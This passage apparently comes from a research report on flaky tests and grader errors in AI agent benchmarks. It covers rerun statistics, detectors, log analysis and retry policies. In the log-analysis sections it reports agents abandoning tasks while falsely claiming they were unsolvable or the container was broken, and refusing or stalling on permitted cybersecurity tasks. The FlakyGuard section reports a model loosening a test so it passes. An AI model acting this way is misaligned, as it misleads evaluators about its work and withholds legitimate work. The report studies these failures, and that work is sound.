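The model behind the score has two unknowns. One, *p*<sub>b</sub>, is the probability that the code or an outside service is in a bad state, which makes the test fail every time. The other, *p*<sub>f</sub>, is the probability that the test fails even though everything is in a good state. This second number is the flakiness score. If the system retries each failed test once, the possible results have these probabilities:

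$$P(\text{pass})=(1-p_b)(1-p_f)$$

$$P(\text{fail, then pass})=(1-p_b)\,p_f(1-p_f)$$

$$P(\text{fail twice})=p_b+(1-p_b)\,p_f^2$$

Dividing the second probability by the first gives *p*<sub>f</sub>. Suppose a test ran on 100 versions of a program, and it passed immediately on 90, failed and then passed on 8, and failed twice on 2. The estimate of *p*<sub>f</sub> is 8/90, or about 9%, and *p*<sub>b</sub> is about 1%. If the test had instead failed twice on all 10 versions it didn't pass immediately, the estimated flakiness would be zero, because the failures look like real faults in the code or a service. Facebook's system also calculates how uncertain each estimate is.

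Facebook began using the score in mid-2018 but gives no figures for how accurately it identifies flaky tests. It found that each testing framework has a minimum level of flakiness, which engineers can estimate by running the simplest possible test. The minimum was well below 1% for unit tests, which check small pieces of code, but reached 10% in some frameworks for end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole application. Evaluators could similarly run a trivial task in their harness and measure how often it fails.

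Public leaderboards have long histories of agent runs, but these are not enough to calculate the score. Each run usually produces a different solution, so a pass after a failure may only mean that the second solution was better. The harness would have to grade each failed solution again and keep both results.

Keeping both verdicts is important because some systems erase the first one. Travis CI, for example, overwrote the original result when a developer restarted a test run, so Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues (2020) had to collect results continuously to find 56,522 restarts for *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI*.

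Even with complete records, Facebook's score would miss some grader errors. The model treats every pass as correct, as developers usually do, so it cannot detect wrong passes. It would also count both incorrect solutions and lasting faults towards *p*<sub>b</sub>, because both cause a failure on every run.

### Predicting flakiness from test code

Several detectors use a language model to classify tests by their source code instead of running them. Researchers usually report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tests that are flaky) and recall (the share of flaky tests that the detector flags). Reported F1 scores for the best detectors were above 0.90. Gültekin and colleagues reproduced three of these detectors and found that much of this success came from how researchers had evaluated them.

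One problem was that the "non-flaky" examples in IDoFT, a widely used dataset, were repaired versions of flaky tests. A detector could therefore learn to recognise typical repairs without learning what makes a test flaky. The software for two of the detectors did not reset the model between rounds of evaluation, so the model had already been trained on some of the examples used to evaluate it. Tests from the same project could also appear in both the training and evaluation data.

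Gültekin and colleagues fixed the reset problem and kept the projects separate. They built a new dataset, C-IDoFT, with 54,468 tests from 57 projects. Its flaky tests come from IDoFT, and developers have confirmed that they are flaky. Its non-flaky tests gave the same result in 500 runs. By the rerun formula, 500 runs have a 99.3% chance of exposing a test that fails 1% of the time. The table shows the results for a detector called Flakify. The C-IDoFT results come from the researchers' own version of it.

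| Dataset | Measure | Same projects in training and evaluation | Separate projects | Always guessing "flaky", separate projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDoFT | Weighted average F1 for both classes | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FlakeFlagger | F1 for flaky tests | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| C-IDoFT | F1 for flaky tests | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With separate projects, the detector did no better than a constant guess on any of the three datasets. On C-IDoFT, it found only 2% of the flaky tests.

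Code can still contain useful clues. On another dataset, FlakeBench, the same detector found 261 of 263 flaky tests in unfamiliar projects. That dataset mostly contains flakiness that is easy to recognise in code, such as a test that relies on the order of an unordered collection. A third detector, FlakyXBert, did better on IDoFT than always guessing the same answer, but it needs labelled examples from each project it examines. On a benchmark with many tasks from a few projects, evaluators might use such a detector to choose which tests to rerun first, but they couldn't rely on it to show that a test isn't flaky.

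General-purpose language models have not solved this problem either. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) asked three models to classify the same tests several times. In the worst case, a quarter of a model's answers changed between repetitions. Gültekin and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as only slightly better than random guessing.

End-to-end tests are more like many agent tasks than unit tests are, because they involve a complete application and often outside services. Gültekin and colleagues searched more than 450,000 automated test runs and found 86 end-to-end tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. One, for a currency-trading site, passed three times and failed 44 times. It failed when live price data didn't arrive within 90 seconds, and nobody could have predicted those failures from the test code alone.

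One of the researchers read the code and logs for all 86 tests and could attribute a cause to 36 of them (42%). Explaining the others would have required more evidence from the runs. Another reader might have explained more, so 42% is a lower bound. Gültekin and colleagues conclude that detectors should judge individual failures using evidence from the run, instead of labelling whole tests from their code.

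### Rerunning the grader without the agent

To find flaky tasks in an agent benchmark, an evaluator has to keep the submitted work fixed. Three kinds of fixed work are useful, and each tests the grader differently.

| What the evaluator reruns | Correct verdict | What an unexpected or changing verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | The grader sometimes rejects correct work |
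| Empty solution | Fail | The grader sometimes accepts a task nobody has done |
| Accepted alternative solution | Pass, if it is correct | The verdict may depend on the approach |
| The agent | Unknown | The agent, the environment or the grader may have varied |

Regrading the same solution uses no model tokens unless the grader is itself a model. Grading 500 reference solutions 29 times each takes 14,500 runs. At two minutes per run, that would be about 480 hours of machine time, close to what SAP uses for reruns in a day.

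Benchmark developers already use parts of this method. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds coding tasks automatically and checks that each task's tests fail without the reference patch and pass with it. This detects many broken tasks, but if a task's tests reject the reference patch 10% of the time, a single check would still accept the task 90% of the time.

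Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took three agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and ran all of each project's tests, including test files that the benchmark doesn't use. When a test passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's, they reran it 20 times with the reference patch to filter out flaky tests. A test that failed 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of passing all 20 reruns and being missed.

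In a second experiment, a language model wrote new tests to expose differences between the agent's patch and the reference. Wang and colleagues ran each test 20 times with each patch and kept it if it passed every time with one patch and failed at least once with the other. This rule is easier for a flaky test to satisfy. A test that failed in 3.4% of runs with either patch would have a 50% chance of passing all 20 runs with a given patch. It would therefore also have a 50% chance of doing so with exactly one of the two patches, and so seeming to reveal a difference. Requiring the test to fail all 20 times with the other patch would almost eliminate that error but would also discard tests that expose an intermittent bug.

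Evaluators can rerun judge models in the same way. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) had GPT-5 check patches against lists of criteria, scoring each criterion five times. The score changed at least once for 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B, with 100 criteria from each. Five repetitions can miss a lot of instability, because a judge that gave an unusual answer 10% of the time would still give five matching scores in 59% of cases. The results still suggest that clearer criteria make a judge more consistent.

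Evaluators should spread the reruns for any of these checks over several days and machines. Otherwise they could miss cases like the seven Django patches that passed every run on one machine and failed every run on another.

### What reruns cannot find

Reruns reveal only verdicts that change, so they miss faults that produce the same wrong verdict every time. In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had accepted failed other tests written by the projects' developers. Correcting those verdicts lowered the three agents' scores by 4.5 points on average. Rerunning SWE-bench's usual tests would not have revealed these errors, because those tests didn't cover the code that the patches had broken.

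Guo and colleagues found another lasting fault in some tasks that their automatic check had accepted. The tests in these tasks could not start until the reference patch had added a particular function or package. The tests therefore failed without the patch and passed with it, as they should in a sound task. But an agent that chose a different name for the function would always fail, as in the Pylint task that OpenAI audited. These tasks accounted for all of the check's false acceptances, and its precision was 92%.

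Reruns of the reference solution also miss failures that depend on the agent's approach. On the statistical task from Terminal-Bench, a solution that needs little memory would pass every time under a tight memory limit, even though an agent that installed large packages could crash. The package cache that Ding and colleagues tested also worked for every reference solution but blocked some correct alternatives.

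Evaluators can look for these failures by grading a varied collection of correct solutions. If 5% of correct solutions use an approach that causes such a failure, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But solutions that the grader has already accepted are not a random sample, because they exclude any approach the grader always rejects, no matter how many are collected.

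To avoid this, someone has to judge the solutions independently of the grader. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) shows one way to do this, although its purpose is to evaluate tests that AI systems write. For each of 619 coding tasks, it provides a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones, and a good set of tests should accept the correct patches and reject the incorrect ones. A benchmark's own grader could be checked the same way, but a correct solution of a kind missing from the pools could still fail every time without the check revealing it.

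## Whether the cause of a failed run can be found

Rerunning a task can show that it is flaky, but not what to repair. A failed download and a bad plan can both make a run fail, so evaluators also need to know the cause to interpret the score. Software engineers look for causes by studying repairs, repeating tests and comparing logs of passing and failing runs. These methods are harder to apply to agents because an agent usually does something different in each run.

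### Ten causes of flaky tests

Luo and colleagues examined 201 code changes that probably fixed flaky tests in open-source projects, and identified the cause of the flakiness in 161 of them. The three most common causes accounted for 77% of those 161. The table pairs each cause with an example for agent benchmarks. The examples for asynchronous waits, resource leaks, input and output, and unordered collections are hypothetical.

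| Cause | Repairs | What goes wrong | Example in an agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous wait | 74 | A test uses a result before it is ready | The grader checks a web server that is still starting |
| Concurrency | 32 | Parallel processes interact in an unintended order | Vehicles in CARLA take slightly different paths, probably because the computer runs its tasks in a different order |
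| Test order | 19 | A test depends on what other tests did before it | Object positions in RoboTwin depend on how many tests have already run |
| Resource leak | 11 | A program doesn't release memory or connections | Old browser windows stay open until the container runs out of memory |
| Network | 10 | A connection fails or is slow | A Go package fails to download during grading |
| Time | 5 | The result depends on the clock | A τ²-bench tool returns the current time, so a replayed message differs from the original |
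| Input and output | 4 | A program handles files badly | The grader reads a results file before the agent's program has finished writing it |
| Randomness | 4 | A test doesn't allow for every random value | A judge model gives different verdicts on the same answer |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 3 | Rounding changes the result | A different batch size changes the rounding, and the model picks another token |
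| Unordered collections | 1 | A test assumes a fixed order | The grader expects database rows in one order, but they can arrive in any order |

(The published counts add up to 163, not 161.)

Luo and colleagues could not explain another 27 repairs, even after spending several hours on each. Evaluators usually have a harder job, because they have to explain a failure before anyone has fixed it.

### Why studies rank the causes differently

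In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran the tests of 22,352 Python projects 400 times and found 7,571 flaky tests. Test order caused 59% of these, while 12% of the repairs that Luo and colleagues classified were for test-order problems. Infrastructure problems, such as failed installations and full disks, caused another 28%. Most of the rest involved networks or random numbers.

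The programming language may explain part of the difference. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) cites studies of JavaScript projects and Android apps in which concurrency was the leading cause. But how researchers look for flaky tests probably matters more. The iDFlakies study reran tests from Java projects in different orders, and about half of the flaky tests it found depended on order. Rerunning tests reveals only the kinds of flakiness that the set-up triggers, and studies of repairs miss any problems that developers didn't notice and fix.

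Therefore, neither ranking shows which causes are most common in agent benchmarks. Infrastructure is probably a more common cause there than the ten categories suggest, since many benchmarks start a new container and install software for every run.

Infrastructure failures are also easy to misread. When Python's package installer failed in the experiment by Gruber and colleagues, the tests reported a missing module or file. The network was sometimes the cause, but the error message didn't show this.

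### Comparing passing and failing runs

Lam, Godefroid and colleagues, in *Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-Scale Industrial Setting*, describe RootFinder, a Microsoft tool that looks for consistent differences between passing and failing runs:

1. Another program adds logging to the test. For every function call, it records the start and end times, the returned value, any error and the thread that made the call.
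2. The test runs 100 times.
3. RootFinder converts each log into true-or-false statements, such as "this call returned the same value as the previous one" or "this call was slow".
4. It puts at the top of its list the statements that consistently separate passing runs from failing ones.

In one example, a test created two alerts and checked that their ID numbers differed. Each ID came from a new random-number generator seeded from the computer's clock. If the program created both generators within the same clock tick, they produced the same number and the test failed. The two numbers matched in every failing run and in no passing run.

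The next table shows how far down RootFinder's list the useful statement was in five cases, without any hints from developers.

| Cause | Statements in the list | Position of the useful statement |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | 408 | 1 |
| Asynchronous wait | 868 | 17 |
| Time | 1,163 | 81 |
| Concurrency | 127,187 | 3,231 |
| Resource leak | | Not found |

These cases illustrate how RootFinder works but don't show how often it succeeds. Measuring that would require someone who knows the code to establish the true cause of each failure, and even experts may disagree about the cause.

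The method also needs logs from both passing and failing runs. Lam and colleagues collected 315 tests that had been flaky on Microsoft's build system, but only 44 both passed and failed in 100 runs on another machine. Another 97 passed every time, and 174 failed every time. Some of the constant failures came from the added logging or from differences between the machines.

A Google tool looks for the point where a failing run first diverges from the most similar passing run. In *De-Flake Your Tests*, Ziftci and Cavalcanti tried it on 83 flaky tests that developers had already fixed. Two developers from other teams read only the tool's reports, and for 68 tests (82%) at least one correctly predicted the fix. Eleven of the 15 unhelpful reports were for tests that had timed out, where the apparent point of divergence depended on when the run was cut off. This would be a serious weakness in diagnosing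 agent runs, since more than half of the failed runs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 hit the time limit.

Agents pose a more basic problem for both tools, because two runs of an agent usually diverge almost immediately, and the first difference may be unrelated to the failure.

With only a few runs, many irrelevant differences between the logs will also match the verdicts by chance. Suppose five runs pass and five fail, and we check 100,000 independent statements about their logs, each with a 50% chance of being true of any run, whether it passed or failed. On average, about 195 of the statements will be true of every passing run and no failing run, or the reverse.

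Comparing replays of one agent's recorded commands avoids much of this problem because the agent's choices stay the same. A tool like RootFinder could then look for a slow call or a changed response from the environment.

### Flaky tests that fail together

Failures can also be easier to explain as a group. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, analysed the 10,000 test runs per project that Alshammari and colleagues had collected from Java projects. They measured how often two tests failed together using the Jaccard distance:

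$$J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in which each test failed. If one test failed in runs 3, 8 and 20, and the other in runs 3, 8, 20 and 41, the tests failed together in three of the four runs, so their distance is 0.25. A distance of 0 means the two tests always failed together.

Of 810 flaky tests, 606 (75%) belonged to one of 45 clusters. The clusters averaged 13.5 tests, and the largest had 113. However, 12 of the 22 projects had no clear clusters.

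Two login tests from one project failed in exactly the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time because the computer refused a connection. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.0064.

Four researchers read error messages and code to find the cause of each cluster of flaky tests. Network problems contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters, and unstable outside services or software to 14. The researchers could not explain two clusters. Parry and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have ranked the causes wrongly because they treated each flaky test as a separate problem.

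Evaluators could look for clusters of failures in agent benchmarks by sorting failed runs by time and machine. If 30 unrelated tasks fail on one machine within ten minutes, an outage is a more likely cause than 30 separate mistakes. An outage could be clear from the timing even if no single trajectory contains enough evidence of it.

### What an outage does to the error bars

The simple standard error assumes that failures are independent, so it's too small when one outage fails many tasks. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing each of 500 tasks when nothing breaks. The harness runs the tasks in batches, and each batch has a 5% chance of an outage that fails every task in it. The expected score is 57%, regardless of the batch size. The variance of the score is

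$$\text{Var}=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)+(B-1)\,q(1-q)\,p^2}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of tasks, *B* the number in each batch, *p* the 60% pass rate, *q* the 5% chance of an outage and *μ* the expected score. The part with *B* comes from tasks failing together. It disappears when each task has its own independent outages.

| Tasks affected by each outage | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points |
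| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 4.7 points |
| 500 | 13.2 points |

With batches of 50, the benchmark has a 40% chance of at least one outage, and each outage lowers the score by about six points. The simple formula would still give a standard error of about 2.2 points.

An evaluator can get a better estimate by treating each batch as one observation. But ten batches are too few for a precise one, and 60% of the time they would include no outage. Repeating the benchmark on different days, as Anthropic suggests, gives more information than repeating it within the same hour.

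### How log analysis works

The usual way to look for the cause of an agent's failed run is log analysis, the systematic study of trajectories and grading records. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide what question they want to answer, check that the logs contain everything needed to answer it, test any automatic labels against human judgments, and measure how the labels relate to success.

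Suppose network errors appear in 40 of 100 runs. Ten of those 40 runs pass (25%), compared with 45 of the other 60 (75%), so runs with a network error are a third as likely to pass. This doesn't prove that the errors caused the failures, because harder tasks may also require more downloads and so run into more network errors. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment. In one experiment they cite, the research organisation Transluce installed missing Python packages in a cybersecurity evaluation, which raised performance by 10%.

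Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, give a more detailed procedure. They illustrate it with tests of agents on cybersecurity challenges, where scores were unexpectedly low:

1. Define the purpose, which was to check whether the scores were valid.
2. Put the logs in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read a sample. Some agents had stopped partway or described necessary steps as too dangerous.
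4. Turn the general question into a specific one, in this case how often agents refused to do the task.
5. Build a scanner, an automatic check for the behaviour. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the researchers gave a language model written definitions of four categories.
6. Compare the scanner's labels with human ones. The two agreed in 99% of cases.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun tasks that an agent refused.

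The second step needs care when the question is about infrastructure, because infrastructure failures may have caused the incomplete runs, and removing those runs would hide the failures.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend checking for environment problems before judging an agent's ability. Signs of these include missing tools, connection timeouts, truncated output and virtual-machine bugs, which an international joint testing exercise encountered. Signs of an agent's own mistakes include invalid commands and repeated use of a tool that keeps failing.

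The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a larger study of 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. The scaffold instructed agents to use a tool on every turn, but two did so less than half the time. Several often gave up, stating in about 30% of their messages that the task could not be solved with the information provided.

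A pass rate alone would have hidden these differences. If a filter stops 30% of attempts and the agent passes half of the rest, its pass rate is 35%. That figure may be accurate for a customer who will use the same filter, but it understates what the model could do without one.

### Faulty tasks in τ-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues used log analysis and results from 13 models to check the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively badly. Two judge models then read the trajectories and reference solutions without seeing the verdicts, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They concluded that half the tasks were faulty.

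| Type of fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the airline's policy | 9 | The reference solution cancels a booking that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The simulated customer books a new flight instead of following the intended request |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

Leaving out the tasks with lasting faults raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original benchmark had therefore understated the agents' consistency by nearly half. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the agents were erratic, when many of their failures came from these faults.

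The corrected figure is still uncertain, because the researchers removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the removed tasks, and removing tasks with such low scores would raise the average even if the tasks were sound. The manual checks make it unlikely that this explains the whole increase, but agents might score above or below 40% on 50 repaired tasks.

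Graders have caused similar errors elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks used by METR. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Finding such errors requires a record of what the grader received and how it scored that, as well as the agent's actions.

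### Errors by judge models and agents

The judge models in the τ-bench study found most of the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones.

| Judge model | Faulty tasks found, out of 25 | Sound tasks flagged, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 |

False alarms would be a bigger problem on a benchmark with fewer faults. If 50 of 500 tasks were faulty and Sonnet 4.5 made errors at the same rates, it would flag 48 faulty tasks and 162 sound ones. Evaluators could use the flags to decide which tasks to inspect, but removing all 210 flagged tasks would do more harm than good.

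Human reviewers also disagree about which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon flagged 24 of the 50 airline tasks, but Kirgis and colleagues flagged only 20 of those. Overall, the two teams agreed on 41 tasks. Sonnet 4.5's labels matched those of the Amazon team on 41 tasks and those of Kirgis and colleagues on 40, so some of its apparent errors may reflect unclear standards for what counts as a faulty task.

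Judge models may not find causes as reliably as the refusal scanner finds refusals (99% agreement), because a refusal is usually visible in the agent's own words, while the cause of a crash may be missing from the trajectory. Even in ordinary end-to-end testing, a researcher with the code and logs could explain only 42% of the flaky tests.

An agent's explanation of its failure is also unreliable. When Dubois and colleagues checked their scanner, they found that some models had abandoned tasks while claiming the task was unsolvable or the container was broken. They counted this as an indirect refusal. A scanner that only searched for complaints about the container would have attributed such failures to the environment.

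An agent's complaint that its environment is broken is sometimes correct, since τ-bench and Terminal-Bench have both contained faulty tasks. An evaluator can check by running the reference solution in a copy of the same container. If the solution fails, the agent may have been right. If it passes, at least one solution works in that container, but the agent may still have had a temporary problem.

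### Records that would help

Many error messages have more than one possible cause. If a program reports a missing file, the agent may have typed the wrong path or deleted the file earlier. The harness may also have failed to copy the file, or an installation may have failed without a clear warning. The table lists records that could distinguish between such causes.

| What the log shows | Possible mistake by the agent | Possible fault in the environment | Useful records |
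|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file | Wrong path, or the agent deleted it | Failed copy or installation | Snapshot of the files at the start, and a list of later changes |
| Killed process | Too many jobs at once | Tight memory limit, or an overloaded machine | Exit code, and peak memory use of the container and the machine |
| Timeout | Slow method | Slow model server or download | Start and end times of every model call and command |
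| Refused connection | Wrong address, or a server the agent forgot to start | Outage | Connection tests from the same machine, and failures in other runs at that time |

One record is often not enough to find the cause of a failed run. For example, exit code 137 on Linux usually means that the system forcibly stopped a process. This often happens when memory runs out, but a harness that stops a container at its time limit can produce the same code. A memory trace would help to distinguish the two. It should include peak memory use, because readings taken every minute could miss a brief spike.

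Extra logging can also change the result it is meant to explain. When Lam and colleagues ran 59 flaky tests with and without their logging, two were flaky only with logging and three only without. Differences this small could be due to chance, but heavy logging uses time and memory that an agent may need.

Snapshots taken during a run would allow a more direct test. If an agent's installation command fails, the evaluator can rerun it 20 times from the snapshot taken just before it. If it succeeds 19 times, the original failure was probably a temporary fault. If it fails every time, the command may be wrong or the environment may have a lasting fault. The evaluator can help to tell which by restoring the snapshot and running a different command that is known to work in a sound copy of the environment. Snapshots don't cover outside services, so the evaluator also needs the timing and connection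 records from the original run to diagnose failures there.

Even with complete records, a failed run can't always be traced to a single cause. When a crash depends on both the agent's choices and the operator's limits, more logging would add detail, but evaluators would still have to decide whether the crash should count against the agent.

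## Whether flaky tasks and crashed runs should be retried, removed or counted

Evaluators have to decide whether to count a failed run as a failure, repeat it or leave it out of the score, even when nobody can tell whether the agent or the environment caused the failure. Software teams make similar choices about flaky tests, and some of what they have learned applies to benchmarks.

### Quarantine in software teams

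Many companies automatically test every code change before merging it, so a flaky test can block a correct change. A team can quarantine the test, which stops it from blocking changes until someone repairs it.

Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 practitioners and reviewed 38 articles for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*. They found that developers usually quarantine flaky tests by hand when they notice them. The team behind Fuchsia, a Google operating system, automated this with a system that finds flaky tests, removes them from the checks on new changes, and reruns each repaired test before putting it back.

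A quarantine is meant to last until a developer repairs the test. The repair requires reproducing the failure and finding its cause, which practitioners rarely manage to do. Four of the 14 interviewees quarantined flaky tests, and four deleted tests they could not repair. Five had knowingly left flaky tests in place, in some cases because the tests failed too rarely to be worth investigating.

Developers rerun flaky tests much more often than they disable them. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022) asked 335 developers, 102 of them at BMW, how often they used various remedies. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), rerunning averaged 2.8 and disabling tests averaged 1.3.

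While a test is in quarantine, bugs in the code it covers are more likely to reach users. Habchi and colleagues interviewed one engineer who objected to quarantine for this reason and another who warned that developers can overuse it until few tests remain.

A flaky test can still catch real bugs. Suppose a test fails at random in 10% of runs. If a new bug breaks the feature it covers, the test fails every time, whereas three random failures in a row happen only once in 1,000 times. Two reruns are enough to make the test useful again. Reruns work less well if the bug is intermittent. If a bug makes the test fail 30% of the time, a team that accepts any pass in three runs will miss it 97% of the time.

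One interviewee described "flaky" failures that came from memory problems in the product. Her team learned of the problems when a customer complained, and she then reproduced the bug by running the relevant test many times.

Gruber and Fraser cite an estimate that about 90% of flakiness comes from the test code, but warn against treating every flaky failure as a false alarm. They also cite a study of Firefox in which versions with failing flaky tests received more crash reports than average. A complicated set of changes could have caused both the flaky failures and the crashes, so this doesn't prove that the tests detected what caused the crashes. Luo and colleagues provide better evidence, since about 23% of the repairs they examined fixed a real bug in the program.

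An agent's code can have intermittent bugs too. If an agent writes a server that occasionally freezes, it will pass sound tests in some runs and fail them in others. An evaluator who removed the task because of these mixed results would discard evidence of a real defect. It is safer to quarantine a task only if its reference solution also gets mixed results.

### Automatic repair at Uber

Tests would spend less time in quarantine if repairs were easier. Li, Behrang and colleagues (2025), in *FlakyGuard*, describe a system that repairs flaky tests at the transport company Uber:

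1. FlakyGuard runs a reported test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure.
2. It records which functions the program calls during a failing run.
3. A language model follows these calls and selects the functions most relevant to the error.
4. The model explains the likely cause and rewrites the test. Its instructions forbid it to change the program itself.
5. FlakyGuard runs the new version 1,000 times and sends it to a developer if every run passes.

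| Stage, over six months | Tests |
|---|---|
| FlakyGuard attempted a repair | 1,115 |
| It reproduced the failure | 798 |
| It produced a fix that passed its checks | 380 |
| Developers accepted the fix | 197 |

Developers accepted repairs for about 18% of the tests. They rejected many other repairs because the model had not used the team's own testing tools or had made an easy fix instead of a proper one.

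For example, one test checks that a program calls a certain function. The function runs in parallel with the test, which sometimes ends before the call happens. When the model was given only the test code, it made the call optional, so the test would pass even if a bug prevented the call. FlakyGuard found the relevant program code and made the test wait for the call. Loosening a benchmark's grader in the same way as the first fix would stop it from occasionally rejecting correct work, but could make it accept wrong work every time.

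Passing 1,000 runs is also weaker evidence of a repair than it seems. A test that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 runs without any repair. FlakyGuard can try up to 18 fixes for each test, so if all 18 were useless, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one passed.

### What retries do to a score

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability *p*, and the evaluator gives it a second attempt after every failure. The agent fails overall only if both attempts fail, so its expected score is

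$$1-(1-p)^2=p+p(1-p)$$

An agent that passes 60% of the time would score 84% if each failed run were retried once. This score is pass@2, which is a legitimate measure if the evaluator labels it that way, but it isn't comparable with another agent's pass@1.

The expected gain from retrying every failure once is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks, which is the variance between runs, σ_w². Devstral-2's results in nano-agent imply a variance of about 0.06, so the retries would raise its score from 63.5% to nearly 70%. An agent that always passes the same 60% of tasks would gain nothing, so retrying every failure favours inconsistent agents.

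Retrying only infrastructure errors avoids this problem if those errors are independent of the agent. Suppose a share *c* of runs crash and the agent succeeds in a share *p* of the rest. Counting crashes as failures gives a score of (1 − *c*)*p*. Retrying each crashed run once raises the score to (1 − *c*²)*p*, and retrying until every run finishes raises it to *p*.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents on tasks such as booking travel and matching invoices, reruns each infrastructure failure once. It records failed services, missing runs and failures by the agent separately, because scoring them all as zero would change what the result means. *UniClawBench* (2026) also labels system-level failures separately. Such labels are reliable only if there is good evidence of what caused each failure. For example, if a harness retried every killed container, an agent that used up its memory whenever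 it got stuck would receive extra attempts.

### When the agent's choices cause the crashes

The next table compares crashes independent of the agent with crashes it causes. In the middle column, random crashes ruin 5% of runs, and the agent passes 60% of the others. In the right-hand column, 30% of runs crash because the agent starts a heavy installation, which always exceeds the memory limit, and it passes 80% of the others.

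| Policy | Random crashes | Crashes caused by installations |
|---|---|---|
| Count crashed runs as failures | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| Retry crashed runs once | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| Retry crashed runs until they finish, or drop them | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Retry every failed run once | 81.5% | 80.6% |

If the crashes are random, 60% is the fairest estimate of the agent's ability. If installations cause the crashes, a user with the same memory limit would see a 56% success rate, so dropping the crashed runs inflates the score by 24 points.

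The error on a larger machine depends on how often the heavy approach succeeds there. If half of the runs with heavy installations succeeded, the agent would pass 71% of all runs, so 80% would still be too high. If all of them succeeded, it would pass 86%, so 80% would be too low. The intact runs don't show how often the heavy approach succeeds because none of them used it. To find out, the evaluator would have to repeat the test with more memory.

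Dropping crashed runs can also inflate a score when the agent's choices don't cause the crashes. Suppose half the tasks are easy and never crash, and the agent passes them 90% of the time. The other half are hard and crash in half of their runs, and the agent passes 30% of the runs that finish. Without crashes, the agent would score 60%. If the evaluator drops the crashed runs and averages over all the remaining runs, the easy tasks make up two thirds of the sample and the score rises to 70%. Retrying each crashed run until it finishes keeps the two halves equal and gives 60%. If each task has several runs, the evaluator could instead average the finished runs within each task, then average across tasks.

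### Retrying only the grader

If the agent has finished and only the grading is in doubt, the evaluator can grade the same work again without giving the agent another attempt. How the evaluator combines the verdicts matters, because a flaky grader can also accept work it normally rejects.

Ding and colleagues found such a case when they regraded patches from SWE-Bench Pro. A Python patch, officially rejected by the benchmark, failed eight of nine runs and passed one with the same grading set-up. The table assumes that this grader passes a wrong patch one time in nine, and that another grader rejects a correct patch one time in ten.

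| Rule | Wrong patch passes | Correct patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Any pass in three runs | 29.8% | 0.1% |
| Majority of three runs | 3.4% | 2.8% |

Accepting any pass almost eliminates wrong failures but makes wrong passes almost three times as common. A majority vote reduces both, but doesn't help if the grader is wrong more than half the time.

### The 23 tasks that OpenAI left out

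Sometimes a task won't run at all on the evaluator's machines. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions could not run on its infrastructure. OpenAI listed all 23 and stated that the score would be 52.1% if they counted as failures.

The omitted tasks included the Astropy task with the faulty list of required tests and the Sphinx task that produced the only mixed verdicts when Ding and colleagues regraded the Darwin Gödel Machine's patches on one machine. Leaving these two out was reasonable. But the omitted tasks were not a random sample, so GPT-4.1's pass rate on them might have differed from 54.6%.

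Companies have also left out different numbers of tasks. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then fixed the remaining problems and used all 500 for later models. Repairing tasks takes more work than omitting them, but it avoids guessing how an agent would have done on the missing ones.

### Evidence bounds

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess can report a range. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, developed a method for checking whether the stored evidence supports a benchmark's verdicts. Using a fixed checklist, they give each completed record one of three labels:

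- Evidence Pass means that the evidence supports the benchmark's claim of success.
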